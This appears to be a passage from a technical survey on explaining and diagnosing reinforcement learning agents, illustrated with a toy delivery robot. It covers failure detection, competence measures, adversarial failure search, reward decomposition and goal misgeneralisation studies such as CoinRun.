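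In these tests, a planning program generated the expected behaviour from an incomplete model of the task, for example one without fuel. No people took part, and real users may have expectations that none of the permitted changes can account for. The method also assumes that the agent does what is best for its rewards. If the taxi made its detour because it was poorly trained, retraining could remove the detour regardless of what the program had changed. Retraining the agent in the unchanged task would help check for this.

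There may also be several explanations to choose from. The delivery robot would take the corridor after any of these changes:

- The penalty for a jam rises from 5 to more than 16.
- The probability of a jam at each attempt rises from 10% to more than about 17%, and the probability of success falls by the same amount.
- The corridor becomes two moves shorter.
- The building's owner closes the shortcut.

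The smallest of these changes depends on how one compares a penalty with the length of a corridor. Finkelstein and colleagues count the elements changed, and by that measure each of the first three changes could count as one. The most useful explanation depends on what the user didn't know. Customers who had never heard of the shortcut would learn the most from the last one. Those who knew about it but thought the robot would avoid any risk of a jam would learn more from the first, because it shows how small the robot's penalty for a jam is.

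## When does the agent struggle or fail?

A customer who knows how small the delivery robot's penalty for a jam is may next ask when the robot jams. This question can mean where the robot fails, where it is uncertain, or what condition describes its failures, and for this robot the answers differ. It fails only in the passage. It is never uncertain, because it takes the shortcut every time. No condition identifies in advance which attempts will jam, because every attempt has the same 10% risk.

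### Dead ends and bottlenecks

A dead end is a state from which the agent can no longer reach its goal, whatever it does. The jam, J, is one. To find dead ends, a program computes the highest probability of reaching the goal from each state under any policy, and picks out the states where it is 0. Comparing this figure with the probability under the learned policy also shows where a different decision would help:

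| State | Probability of delivery under this policy | Highest under any policy |
|---|---|---|
| Start, S | 8/9 | 1 |
| Passage, N | 8/9 | 8/9 |
| Jam, J | 0 | 0 |

At S, one move before it can fail, the robot gives up a guaranteed delivery. Once it is in the passage, it can only keep trying, so no policy could do better there. A developer who watched only the jams might try to change what the robot does in the passage rather than at S.

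*Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) uses exact probabilities of this kind to test whether language models can identify which states are safety-critical.

An agent can also get stuck in a state that is not a dead end. In *IXDRL*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2023) trained an agent to play Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. The agent often destroyed most of the bricks and then bounced the ball through empty space in an endless loop. A better player could presumably have hit the remaining bricks, so the cause was the policy, not the game. Such a state has a 0 in the first column of the table and a higher number in the second. An operator can rescue an agent from it by taking over, but not from a dead end.

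A bottleneck is a state, other than the start and the goal, that every successful run must pass through. The passage is a bottleneck for the learned policy, because this robot never reaches the dock without entering it, but not for the environment, because a robot could take the corridor instead. If someone blocked the passage for a day, this robot would deliver nothing, even though the corridor was open.

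Recorded runs are not enough to tell these two kinds of bottleneck apart. Someone has to close the passage in a model or simulator and check whether any actions still lead to the dock.

### Measures of competence

In *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022) record what the agent's networks output at each step of its runs. This approach doesn't require a model that a program could analyze exhaustively, which many agents lack. They turn the outputs into five measures, and IXDRL adds two more, stochasticity and familiarity. Most of the measures range from −1 to 1.

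| Measure | What it is meant to show | How the program computes it |
|---|---|---|
| Value | How close the agent is to its goals | The agent's estimate of its expected return, rescaled so that the lowest estimate in all runs is −1 and the highest is 1 |
| Confidence | How clearly the agent prefers one action | 1 − 2J, where J is 0 if one action has all the probability and 1 if all actions are equally likely |
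| Goal conduciveness | Whether the situation is improving | The slope of the value over the last few steps |
| Incongruity | Whether the outcome was a surprise | The reward plus the value of the new state, minus the value of the previous state, divided by the range of rewards |
| Riskiness | How much a wrong action would matter | The best action value minus the worst, or a substitute based on action probabilities |
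| Stochasticity | How random the environment is | The spread of the returns the agent predicts, for agents that learn a whole distribution of returns |
| Familiarity | How much experience the agent has with the situation | The agreement between several models that predict the next state |

J is the normalised entropy of the action probabilities. With n possible actions, it is

J = −(1 / log n) × sum over all actions a of π(a | s) × log π(a | s)

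Suppose a robot at S takes the shortcut with probability 0.9 and the corridor with probability 0.1, and never goes to the charger. Then J is about 0.30, and the robot's confidence is 0.41. The original robot, which always takes the shortcut, has a confidence of 1.

The programs need only data from the current and earlier steps, so they could in principle warn an operator during a run. For the delivery robot, these warnings would be of little use. Its expected return is highest in the passage (7.22), so the value measure is at its maximum in the only place where the robot can jam. Incongruity reveals a jam only after it has happened. The robot receives −6, including the penalty for the attempt, and loses the 7.22 it could expect, for a total of −13.22, or −0.88 after division by the reward range of 15.

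Riskiness has a different problem. The StarCraft II agent described below learned action probabilities, not action values, so Sequeira and colleagues used this substitute:

riskiness = 2 × (highest action probability − second-highest) − 1

The robot that takes the shortcut nine times in ten would score 0.6 at S whether the penalty for a jam was 5 points or 500. Much like confidence, the substitute measures how strongly the agent prefers its most likely action and doesn't take into account how much harm a wrong action would do.

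### What the measures showed in StarCraft II

Sequeira and colleagues trained an agent on a battle in the strategy game StarCraft II. The agent commands infantry and has to destroy an enemy command centre. It can also attack secondary targets to win tanks or aircraft as reinforcements. The aircraft are especially valuable because they can fly over obstacles and the command centre has no defence against them. The agent destroyed the command centre in 36% of 1,000 test runs, lost all its units in 25% and ran out of time in 39%.

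The researchers then grouped the runs using only the measures, not the scores or outcomes. A program aligned each pair of runs, stretching them in time where necessary, calculated how much their measures differed, and merged similar runs into clusters. The best solution had eight clusters, but one contained a single run, so the researchers used the second-best, which had seven. They watched the runs to find out what those in each cluster had in common.

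| What happens in the cluster | Value | Confidence | Riskiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marauders (infantry) attack, but fail or die | −0.48 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Marauders win tanks, then wander around | −0.71 | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Marines (infantry) attack an unprotected command centre, or attack a secondary target and die | −0.39 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Marines win tanks, then die in a second attack; the tanks wander around | −0.69 | −0.26 | −0.13 |
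| Marines win aircraft, which destroy the command centre | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| As above, but all the marines die (3 runs) | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Marines destroy both secondary targets, win tanks, then wander around | −0.65 | −0.25 | −0.17 |

In all three clusters where the agent won tanks, its confidence was low and the tanks wandered around, so the agent had probably not learned what to do with them. A sensible next step for a developer would be to train it more in situations with tanks.

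To find the causes of unusual moments, the researchers also trained a second model to predict each measure from 529 facts about the battle, such as the number and health of the units. They then used SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs, to estimate how much each fact contributed. In one run, the agent's confidence in using its aircraft fell suddenly around step 85. The aircraft had turned away from the command centre to help ground units that were fighting enemy infantry. The researchers suggest that a user could tell the agent to keep its ground units out of fights when it has aircraft.

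IXDRL applied the clustering to 1,000 runs of Breakout, each of which ended when the agent lost a life. One cluster contained 63 runs that all lasted 166 steps, scored 37 points and ended when the agent missed a ball on the right. This repetition makes the failure easy to reproduce and study, but it also means that the 1,000 runs contained many near-copies and covered less of the game than 1,000 distinct runs would have.

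### Confident and wrong

The StarCraft II results also show that low confidence is not the same as failure. Confidence was 0.31 in the cluster where marines sometimes died attacking a secondary target, and only slightly higher, at 0.36, in the cluster where the aircraft won. It was highest, at 0.72, in the three runs where all the marines died, although the aircraft may still have won those battles.

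Low confidence can also be harmless. IXDRL studies a simulated one-legged robot that hops forward. Its confidence in controlling its foot was lowest in mid-air, when moving the foot makes little difference.

Confidence is especially unreliable in unfamiliar situations. The program calculates it from the action probabilities, and a network can give one action almost all the probability even in a state unlike any in its training. If someone left a ladder across the shortcut, the delivery robot might still choose the shortcut with high confidence.

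Familiarity is meant to detect such cases. It requires several models trained on different samples of the agent's experience, because these models tend to disagree where the agent has little experience. Of the three agents in IXDRL, only the hopping robot had such models. The models can also agree on a wrong prediction, which would make an unfamiliar situation look familiar.

Average incongruity is 0 whenever the agent's value estimates are correct, no matter how random the outcomes are. For the delivery robot, an attempt at the passage has an average incongruity of exactly 0 because small positive surprises when it succeeds cancel out the large negative ones when it jams. Sequeira and colleagues concluded from an average near 0 that most situations in the StarCraft II runs were highly predictable, but such an average is also consistent with random outcomes. The spread of the incongruity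 values would be more informative.

Neither study tested whether the measures predict failure. The averages in the table cover whole runs, including the time after the agent had lost its units, so they don't show whether the measures changed before the loss. A test of prediction would record the measures at each step, set a threshold for an alarm, and count how many failures the alarm caught in time and how many false alarms it raised. In an earlier user study, Sequeira and Gervasio used short clips selected using the measures. Some measures conveyed the agent's abilities better than others, and using a variety of measures helped people understand what the agent could and could not do.

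### Searching for rare failures

Measures taken from ordinary runs also miss failures that never occur in those runs. A second algorithm can instead search for situations in which the agent fails.

Suppose a developer retrains the delivery robot to use the corridor, but the corridor is less safe than it is in the model. The robot gets stuck at a corner if someone has left a cart there and the parcel is wide. If a cart is there in one delivery out of 50 and one parcel in 20 is wide, the robot gets stuck about once in 1,000 deliveries. A tester who watched 1,000 ordinary deliveries would have a 37% chance of seeing no failure. An algorithm that can place carts and choose parcels would find the failure in at most four runs, one for each combination of cart or no cart and wide or narrow parcel.

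Realistic simulators have too many combinations to try them all. The algorithm therefore scores how close each run came to failure, for example by the robot's smallest distance from an obstacle, and changes the situation to bring later runs closer. Because it searches for difficult situations, the failure rate in its runs is a poor estimate of the rate in normal use. In the example, one of the four runs fails, but the real rate is one in 1,000, because that is how often a cart and a wide parcel occur together (1/50 × 1/20).

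Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, looked for the weak points of an agent that steers towards a goal past obstacles:

1. They recorded 500 runs and used them to find safety-critical states, where the estimated risk of the agent's action exceeded a limit.
2. They ran the agent another 500 times. In a set share of the safety-critical states, an adversarial policy, trained to cause collisions, chose the action instead.
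3. They compared summaries of the agent's behaviour with and without this interference.

When the adversarial policy took over in half of these states, the agent's safety fell by about 72%. Safety here means the share of the maximum run length during which the agent acts safely.

The result shows how much damage a few bad actions can do near obstacles, which is useful to know if someone could tamper with the controls. It does not show that the agent would choose those actions itself. By contrast, in the search for carts and wide parcels the robot chooses every action, so any failure results from its own choices.

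A solver can also search a whole region of states at once. In an example from *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), the user asks whether a lunar lander's policy would push it downwards in any state close to the ground. If the solver finds such a state, the lander may crash. If it finds none, the policy never takes this action in that region, even in states that no test run has visited. The solver checks only which action the policy chooses, so it may find a state that the lander never enters. The user also has to think of a danger before the solver can check for it. The paper describes designing queries that cover all risks as an open problem, and its experiments used 500 random queries per environment to measure how long verification takes.

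### Explaining risk and reducing it

Shefin and colleagues use the risk estimates to explain the agent as well as to attack it. Their method, xSRL, trains two more networks for an already trained policy. One estimates the reward the agent can still expect after an action, and the other the future cost of breaking safety rules. If each violation has a cost of 1 and ends the run, the second network estimates the probability of a violation. For the delivery robot, that probability would be 1/9 for the shortcut and 0 for the corridor.

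xSRL discounts future costs, so dangers further in the future add less to its risk estimate. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision that is certain to happen 50 steps ahead would have an estimated risk of only about 0.61.

xSRL displays both estimates on a policy abstraction, drawn as a graph. The graph comes from CAPS, an earlier method by the same team, which also labels each group of states in English. The risk shown for a group is an average over its states. If a group contains 99 safe states and one in which the agent is certain to crash, the graph would show a risk of 1%.

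The researchers tested how well the graphs match five versions of the agent. The graphs predicted the original agent's action correctly in 63% of cases, but only in 32% to 43% for agents that were under attack or had safety measures. The error in the risk estimates ranged from 33% to 63%. The paper's introduction mentions an error of less than 33.5% "even under adversarial attacks", but only one of the five versions had an error that low.

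In one study, 270 people watched videos of the agent succeeding normally, failing under attack, and succeeding under attack with a safety measure. Each person then received one of three types of explanation. They answered questions about what the agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach its goal safely. They also chose the safer of two agents. The last column averages the results for three safety measures.

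| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agent | Correct answers, protected agent | Chose the safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk and reward estimates only | 48% | 69% | 70% |
| Graph only (CAPS) | 60% | 74% | 84% |
| Graph with estimates (xSRL) | 60% | 77% | 81% |

Most of the benefit came from the graph. Adding the risk estimates made no difference for the unprotected agent, whose failures people most need to understand. Shefin and colleagues consider their results to confirm the hypothesis that the combination works better than either part alone, but the results support this only for the protected agents, where the gain over the graph alone was less than four percentage points.

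The estimates are more convincing as a way to prevent failures. xSRL can add a shield, a program that checks the risk of each action the agent chooses. If the risk exceeds a limit, a separate safety policy chooses the action instead. The original policy needs no retraining. In the tests, the shielded agent with the best safety policy was the least affected by the attack.

With a risk limit of 5%, a shield would reject the delivery robot's shortcut at S, and a good safety policy would choose the corridor. The robot would never jam, but its expected return would fall from 6.22 to 5. With a limit of 15%, the shield would never intervene, because the estimated risk stays at 11% until the robot jams.

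### When actions go wrong

An agent can also fail because its actions don't have their usual effects. *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems* (Natan, Stern and Kalech, 2026) defines the problem of finding the cause. The diagnosis program receives the policy, a simulator of normal operation and a series of observations. It calculates how likely these observations would be if everything worked normally, and looks for a fault if that likelihood is below a threshold.

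Chance makes this harder, as the delivery robot example shows. The shortcut normally always leads from S to the passage, so if the robot takes it and ends up in the corridor, that single observation proves a fault. A jam doesn't prove one, because jams also happen in normal operation. Even three jams in three deliveries are possible without a fault, though suspicious, since their probability is (1/9)³, or about 0.14%.

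A diagnosis can be more specific if the program models the effects of possible faults. Suppose a worn wheel doubles the probability of a jam per delivery to 2/9. Three jams in a row are then eight times as likely as with a good wheel. A program that models only normal operation can report that something is wrong in the passage, but not that the wheel is the likely cause.

Natan and colleagues also explain that diagnosis is harder when policies act at random, faults come and go, or observations are missing. To help others develop diagnosis programs, they recorded runs of up to 200 steps in seven standard environments, including Taxi, FrozenLake and Breakout. They caused the faults by replacing some of the policy's actions with others, using ten replacement patterns in most environments. They have not tested a diagnosis program on these runs yet.

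Their definition excludes the failures that worry many users most, in which every action works as intended but the policy chooses poorly. During these failures, the observations match normal operation. Checking a run against rules about what the agent should achieve may help. *Pointwise-in-time diagnostics for reinforcement learning during training and runtime* (2024) does this at each step, showing whether and when an agent completes its subtasks.

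### From a set of failures to a condition

A list of failures is more useful if someone can state what they have in common. In the study by Amitai and colleagues, where students looked for a planted fault, one student did this by hand. The student suspected that the car went out of control when it was above another car in lane 2, and searched for clips that matched. To check whether both conditions were necessary, the student also searched for clips of cars above another car in any lane, and of cars in lane 2. After seven queries and 28 clips, the student settled on the right answer.

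Query checking automates this search. The user writes a rule with a blank, and a program finds the conditions that make the rule true. William Chan's original version, from the early 2000s, applied to models of a system. Huang and Cleaveland (2020), in *Temporal-Logic Query Checking over Finite Data Streams*, adapted the technique to recorded runs. One of their examples asks which conditions always lead to an error at some later point. "Whenever ?, the next step is failure" is a stricter version:

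G (? → X failure)

G again means "always" and X means "in the next step". The program builds an automaton that recognises violations of the rule, with the blank still open. For each recorded run, it combines the automaton with the run and finds the conditions that make a violation impossible.

For this simple rule, the search is easy to follow by hand. Suppose the robot in the corridor has made three deliveries: a narrow parcel without a cart at the corner, a wide parcel without a cart, and a wide parcel with a cart. Whenever the robot was about to move, it was in one of these situations:

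| Robot's position | Cart at the corner | Parcel | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsewhere | No | Narrow | Moved on |
| Elsewhere | No | Wide | Moved on |
| Elsewhere | Yes | Wide | Moved on |
| At the corner | No | Narrow | Moved on |
| At the corner | No | Wide | Moved on |
| At the corner | Yes | Wide | Stuck |
| Elsewhere | Yes | Narrow | Never observed |
| At the corner | Yes | Narrow | Never observed |

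A condition that fits must be false in the first five situations. It can be true or false in each of the other three, so eight (2³) conditions fit. They include "at the corner with a cart", "at the corner with a cart and a wide parcel" and "a cart and a narrow parcel". The last one fits only because that combination never occurred. The eight also include a condition that is never true.

*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) examines the same weakness, called vacuity, in rules that agents are meant to follow. In one example, an agent crossing a frozen lake must visit a "reset" square if it has entered an "act" square. One path enters both squares, and another avoids the act square. Both reach the goal in eight moves and satisfy the rule, but the reset requirement mattered only on the first path. Bacchiani therefore measures the share of successful runs in which part of a rule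 had no effect. Bacchiani also computes whether another policy could have made that part matter, to distinguish what the environment forces from what the agent has learned.

The original delivery robot never goes to the charger, so it satisfies "whenever the robot is at the charger, the next step is a jam" with probability 1. A query checker should therefore show how often each condition occurred and reject any query whose condition never occurred.

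One more run, with a narrow parcel and a cart, would settle the example. If the robot delivers the parcel, every situation will have occurred, and only two of the eight conditions will remain: "at the corner with a cart and a wide parcel", and the one that is never true. A tester can therefore learn more from one well-chosen run than from many repeats, and can use the list of unobserved situations to choose it.

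The condition in the rule may also not cover every failure. To check this, the user can reverse the rule and ask what is true whenever the next step is a failure. If the robot also gets stuck on a wet floor, the condition about carts could be correct but cover only half the failures.

Query checking also has practical limits. Three predicates allow 256 different conditions, and five allow more than four billion. Huang and Cleaveland avoid listing them all by returning ranges of conditions, but the worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the size of the automaton. They tested their program on artificial sales data, not on agents, and used only three predicates at a time when showing that its answers are readable. Shortening a long condition without making it false is a separate problem. *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* (2022) describes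 strategies by inferring whole rules from an agent's runs, which requires no blank to fill in.

A more basic difficulty is that failure can depend on chance. The original robot sometimes jams in the passage and sometimes gets through. If the user asks when failure is certain, a single success rules out "in the passage" as an answer, and only conditions that never occurred would remain. For such failures, the user should instead ask when the probability of failure exceeds a limit, such as 5%.

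A condition found in recorded runs may also have exceptions that nobody has seen. Testers can look for them by starting new runs in many different situations that meet the condition. If the robot gets stuck in 60 out of 60 such runs, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that exceptions make up at most 5% of the situations the runs were drawn from. A solver can check whether the policy takes the dangerous action in every state that meets the condition.

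The strongest way to confirm the condition is to check it on a complete model of the agent's behaviour, or to run the original query on that model, as Chan's version does. A model built from sampled runs, like the one Boggess and colleagues use, is not enough. The model also needs to include the relevant facts. The original model of the delivery robot left out carts and parcel widths, so checking it could not have revealed that the robot could get stuck at the corner.

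## Which goals drive its actions?

The delivery robot keeps using a passage where it sometimes jams, so its owner may ask what it is trying to achieve. "Goal" can mean at least four things here, and the evidence for each comes from a different place:

| Meaning of "goal" | For the delivery robot | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| The reward used in training | +10 for a delivery, −1 per move, −5 for a jam | The designers' training code |
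| The subgoal it is pursuing now | At S: get into the passage | A simulation of the next few steps, or the agent's list of subtasks if it has one |
| The goal that best predicts its behaviour | Several fit, including "deliver quickly" and "go through the passage" | Its runs, especially in new situations |
| A goal represented inside the network | Unknown until someone examines the network | The values the network computes |

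An agent may behave as if it were pursuing a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. Its network may also contain nothing that corresponds to a goal. For the delivery robot, the rule "at S, take the shortcut" would be enough to produce its behavior.

### Splitting the reward into parts

Many rewards are sums of several parts. The reward for OpenAI's agents in the video game Dota 2 had more than ten, including kills, deaths and net worth. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep these parts separate. Their program learns one action value for each component c of the reward, and together these make up the usual action value:

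Q(s, a) = sum over all components c of Q_c(s, a)

The delivery robot's reward has three components: deliveries, time and jams. A run through the shortcut takes 2.11 moves on average. At S, the action values split as follows:

| Component | Shortcut | Corridor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 8.89 | 10 | −1.11 |
| Time | −2.11 | −5 | +2.89 |
| Jams | −0.56 | 0 | −0.56 |
| Total | 6.22 | 5 | +1.22 |

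Time is the only component that favours the shortcut, and the 2.89 points it saves outweigh the losses of 1.11 and 0.56. A developer can check this by changing the penalty for each move. With no penalty, the corridor would be worth 10 and the shortcut 8.33. The corridor remains the better choice until the penalty reaches about 0.58 points per move.

With ten components, a full table would be hard to take in. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which contains only the components needed to settle the comparison. For the robot, the program finds it like this:

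1. It adds up the shortcut's disadvantages, which come to 1.67.
2. It takes the advantages, from largest to smallest, until their sum exceeds 1.67. Time is enough on its own.
3. It removes the smallest advantage it has just taken and looks for the fewest disadvantages that outweigh what is left. This shows why that advantage was necessary. Without time nothing is left, so one disadvantage is enough, and the program picks the largest, which is lost deliveries.

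The user would learn that the shortcut saves 2.89 points of time and loses 1.11 points in deliveries. The answer leaves out the jam penalty, even though jams also cause the lost deliveries. With each jam, the robot loses 5 points as a penalty and the 10 it would have earned, so jams account for the whole 1.67-point loss. A split that puts both losses under one heading would be more useful to a customer worried about jams.

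How the designers split the reward also affects the length of the answer. Suppose they had labelled half the penalty for each move as time and half as energy. Each would then favour the shortcut by 1.44 points, and the program would need both to exceed the 1.67 points against it. Either one alone would outweigh the lost deliveries, but not the lost deliveries and the jam penalty together. The program would therefore report all four components, even though the robot would behave exactly the same.

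### When the parts are wrong

The components have to describe what the agent will actually do. In an older method called HRA, each component's estimate assumes that the agent will later do what is best for that component alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested it in a small grid world with gold, treasure and cliffs. The agent stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall until the run ended. Its gold estimate assumed that it would later fetch the gold, and its treasure estimate assumed that it would later fetch the treasure. Taking the treasure would have ended the run before it could fetch the gold, so walking into the wall had a higher estimated value.

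The newer method avoids this by updating every component using the same next action, the one with the highest total. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that the components then converge to the correct values if the program stores them in a table. They have no such proof for neural networks, but in the grid world the learned values came very close to the exact ones.

They also applied the method to a simulated lunar lander. Its designers had added shaping rewards, extra points that guide learning, such as points for getting closer to the landing pad. Just above the ground, the shaping rewards for distance and speed determined almost every choice, although one would expect the penalty for crashing to matter most there. The agent landed safely, but a developer should know that its behaviour depends on these extra points, because they could favour the wrong action in a situation the designers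 had not considered.

Reward decomposition requires access to the training reward, which an outside auditor often won't have, and the reward has to split into parts people can understand. The numbers are estimated returns, so they show how much reward an action is expected to bring, not how the network chose it. A robot that had learned to take the nearest opening would have the same table at S as one that had learned to weigh time against jams.

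### The subgoal of the moment

*Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) describes a program that tells people what an agent is currently doing as it plays a clone of *Super Mario Bros.* The program simulates the next two seconds and adds up each component of the reward. It reports the component with the highest total as the current subgoal, such as making progress or killing an enemy. A template combines the subgoal with the action, two relevant facts about the situation and an estimate of the danger.

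In one test, Mario ran into an enemy whenever there were coins above him. The explanation gave "make progress" as the goal and described running to the right as certain to be safe. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi suspect that the agent had learned an inaccurate model of the game. If so, the explanation accurately reported the agent's mistaken estimate.

The answer also depends on how far ahead the program looks. If it looked two moves ahead from S, the delivery robot would earn an average of 8 points for deliveries, and the program would report "deliver the parcel". A robot in the corridor would earn nothing for deliveries in its first two moves and lose 2 points for time. Deliveries and jams would tie for the highest total at 0, so the program would have no basis for naming either as the subgoal.

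Users could also correct the subgoal by choosing another from a menu. The program then retrained Mario in similar situations with only that reward, which took 5 to 30 seconds. Of 13 users without expertise in reinforcement learning, 12 got Mario to finish a level that he could not finish before. The study had no comparison group without explanations, so it is unclear how much the subgoal answers contributed.

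Some agents have explicit subgoals. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a high-level policy chooses between low-level policies that each handle one subtask, so a program can report the current choice. Saulières lists 20 works of this kind, although researchers originally developed the approach to improve performance. One of them, by Rietz and colleagues, adds reward decomposition to explain single actions as well.

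### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Anyone who doesn't know the training reward has to infer the agent's goals from its behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program looks for rewards that would make the observed behaviour the best choice. Usually more than one reward fits, for two reasons that *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) takes from earlier work by Amin and Singh.

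Some reward functions differ but always lead to the same behaviour. This ambiguity is mostly harmless. For example, if the designers doubled all of the delivery robot's rewards, it would act as before in every building, so no test could detect the difference.

Other rewards lead to the same behaviour in the situations observed so far but could lead to different behaviour elsewhere. The robot's runs would look the same if the designers had rewarded it for going through the passage instead of for deliveries. A tester could tell these goals apart by moving the dock to where the charger is now. A robot that aims to make deliveries would go straight to the dock, while one that aims to go through the passage would still take that route. The test works only if the robot can observe where the dock is.

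Bayes' rule describes how much such a test reveals:

P(goal | run) is proportional to P(run | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose a tester starts out thinking the robot is equally likely to be pursuing deliveries or the passage. If the robot would behave the same way with either goal, the odds stay even after a thousand deliveries. Now suppose the dock has moved and the robot takes the shortcut, which it would do 5% of the time if it were pursuing deliveries and 95% of the time if it were pursuing the passage. After this single run, the probability that it is pursuing the passage rises from 50% to 95%.

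### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco and colleagues showed that trained agents can competently pursue the wrong goal, which they call goal misgeneralisation. Their best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The agent was correctly rewarded only for reaching the coin, which is worth 10 points, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still played well but generally ignored the coin and continued to the end.

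"Go to the right" and "go to the wall at the end" both fit this behaviour, so the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right.

Like many agents, this one learned both an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates the expected return. The critic's estimates were highest next to the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. An explanation based on the critic would therefore have identified the wall as the goal, although the actor did not stop there. Reward decomposition could misidentify the goal in the same way if one network chooses the actions and another estimates their value.

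In another game, the agent had to collect keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Collecting keys had been a sensible subgoal in training, and the agent still pursued it in these mazes.

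Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a run to tell a wrong goal from a loss of skill. One assumes that the agent is pursuing some goal, and the other that it is following a fixed rule without a goal. If the first explains the run better and the reward is low, the agent has the wrong goal. In a small grid world, a policy that walked to where its target used to be had a 99.99% probability of pursuing a goal, compared with about 7% for a policy that got stuck after its starting point had moved.

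This calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and it requires a list of the possible goals in advance. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also notes that Langosco and colleagues do not formally define low reward.

### How much variety prevents a wrong goal?

In CoinRun, the agent pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere.

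Another paper, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on the original levels, where the coin was always on the right. The agent then kept learning, without rewards, in levels with the coin elsewhere, and came to pursue the coin. In the paper's tests, a baseline agent got the coin in 55.5% of levels, and the standard agent did only slightly better, possibly because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. A developer who saw only the standard agent's score might be misled into thinking it was looking for the coin more than half the time.

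Other tasks need more variety. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze and varied the share of levels that distinguished the right goal from the wrong one. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" nearly always worked. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish. The third was a version of the game with keys and chests. With standard training, the mouse learned the right goal in the dish maze once 1% of the levels distinguished the two goals, but it needed about 10% in the other two mazes.

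The researchers also proved why a high training score is weak evidence about the goal. Suppose each level is worth at most 1 point and the goals can be distinguished in only one level in 100. An agent pursuing the wrong goal then loses at most 0.01 points per level on average, which may be too little for training to correct.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried training methods that favor levels with high regret, the difference between the best possible return and the agent's own. An agent that always runs to the corner has high regret in levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so it trains on more of those levels. If training produces a policy whose worst regret is within a small margin of the lowest achievable, that policy provably cannot have a seriously wrong goal in any level of the environment.

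In practice, the methods don't always find such a policy. In the maze with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of the levels distinguished between the goals. The most advanced one succeeded in all three environments even when only one level in 100,000 did, but it relied on a program that calculated the best possible return for every level. When it had to estimate this return from the agent's runs, it did worse than standard training in the game with keys and chests. All these methods also need a correct reward in the unusual levels, where designers are most likely to have overlooked something.

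The same study includes a simple map for showing people what an agent has learned. The researchers kept a maze's walls and the mouse's starting point fixed, placed the cheese in 122 positions, and coloured each position by the mouse's average return. A mouse that pursues the corner does well only when the cheese is in or near it. The map can't prove that a mouse pursues cheese in every maze, but it would quickly reveal one that pursues the corner instead.

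### Reading intentions from a graph

Someone who can only watch an agent can still test specific ideas about its goals. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) do this with a policy abstraction. They describe each observed state by a few predicates, such as "holding a dish" or "the pot is finished", and count how often each action and next state follow.

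The user then suggests a "desire", defined as an action in a certain kind of state. In the cooking game Overcooked, one desire was to hand over soup when standing at the counter with soup in hand. For each state, the program calculates the probability that the agent will fulfil the desire from there, which is a reach probability on the graph. This probability is called the strength of the agent's "intention". The program reports only intentions above a threshold set by the user.

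The program can then answer several questions. In one state, an agent stood at a finished pot with a dish in its hand:

- **What do you intend to do?** Serve soup, with a strength of 0.82.
- **How?** Pick up the soup, go right, go down and hand it over. Along this path, the strength rises to 0.89 and then to 1.
- **Why pick up the soup?** It is 99% likely to increase the strength of the intention, by an expected 0.01.

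The last answer makes an essential step look almost pointless. The intention in a state is an average over the actions the agent is likely to take there. If the agent nearly always picks up the soup, the average already includes that action, so taking it raises the intention very little. For an agent that always takes the same action in a state, the expected increase is 0. The delivery robot, for example, has an 8/9 chance of delivery both before and after taking the shortcut. A comparison with the corridor would be more useful, but the graph has no data on a route the robot never takes. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that questions about such actions are difficult for their method.

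A lower threshold lets the program explain more of the agent's behaviour, but more of the intentions it reports go unfulfilled. For the delivery robot, a threshold of 0.9 would rule out any intention to deliver, and a threshold of 0.1 would allow an intention to jam if a user suggested it, because the robot jams with probability 1/9.

Probability alone also cannot distinguish a goal from a means or a side effect. At S, the intention to enter the passage would have a strength of 1 and the intention to deliver only 0.89, even though the designers gave no reward for entering the passage. The results are therefore best read as forecasts of what the agent will do.

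These tests can still show that a user's idea about an agent's goals is wrong. In one Overcooked kitchen, an agent regularly added onions to the pot but never handed over soup when it had the chance. Another agent in the same kitchen was never in a position to fulfil any of the suggested desires, so the user would have to suggest others. Testing ideas over many runs is more reliable than watching a few, because people readily see intentions in anything that moves with apparent purpose.

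### Looking for plans inside the network

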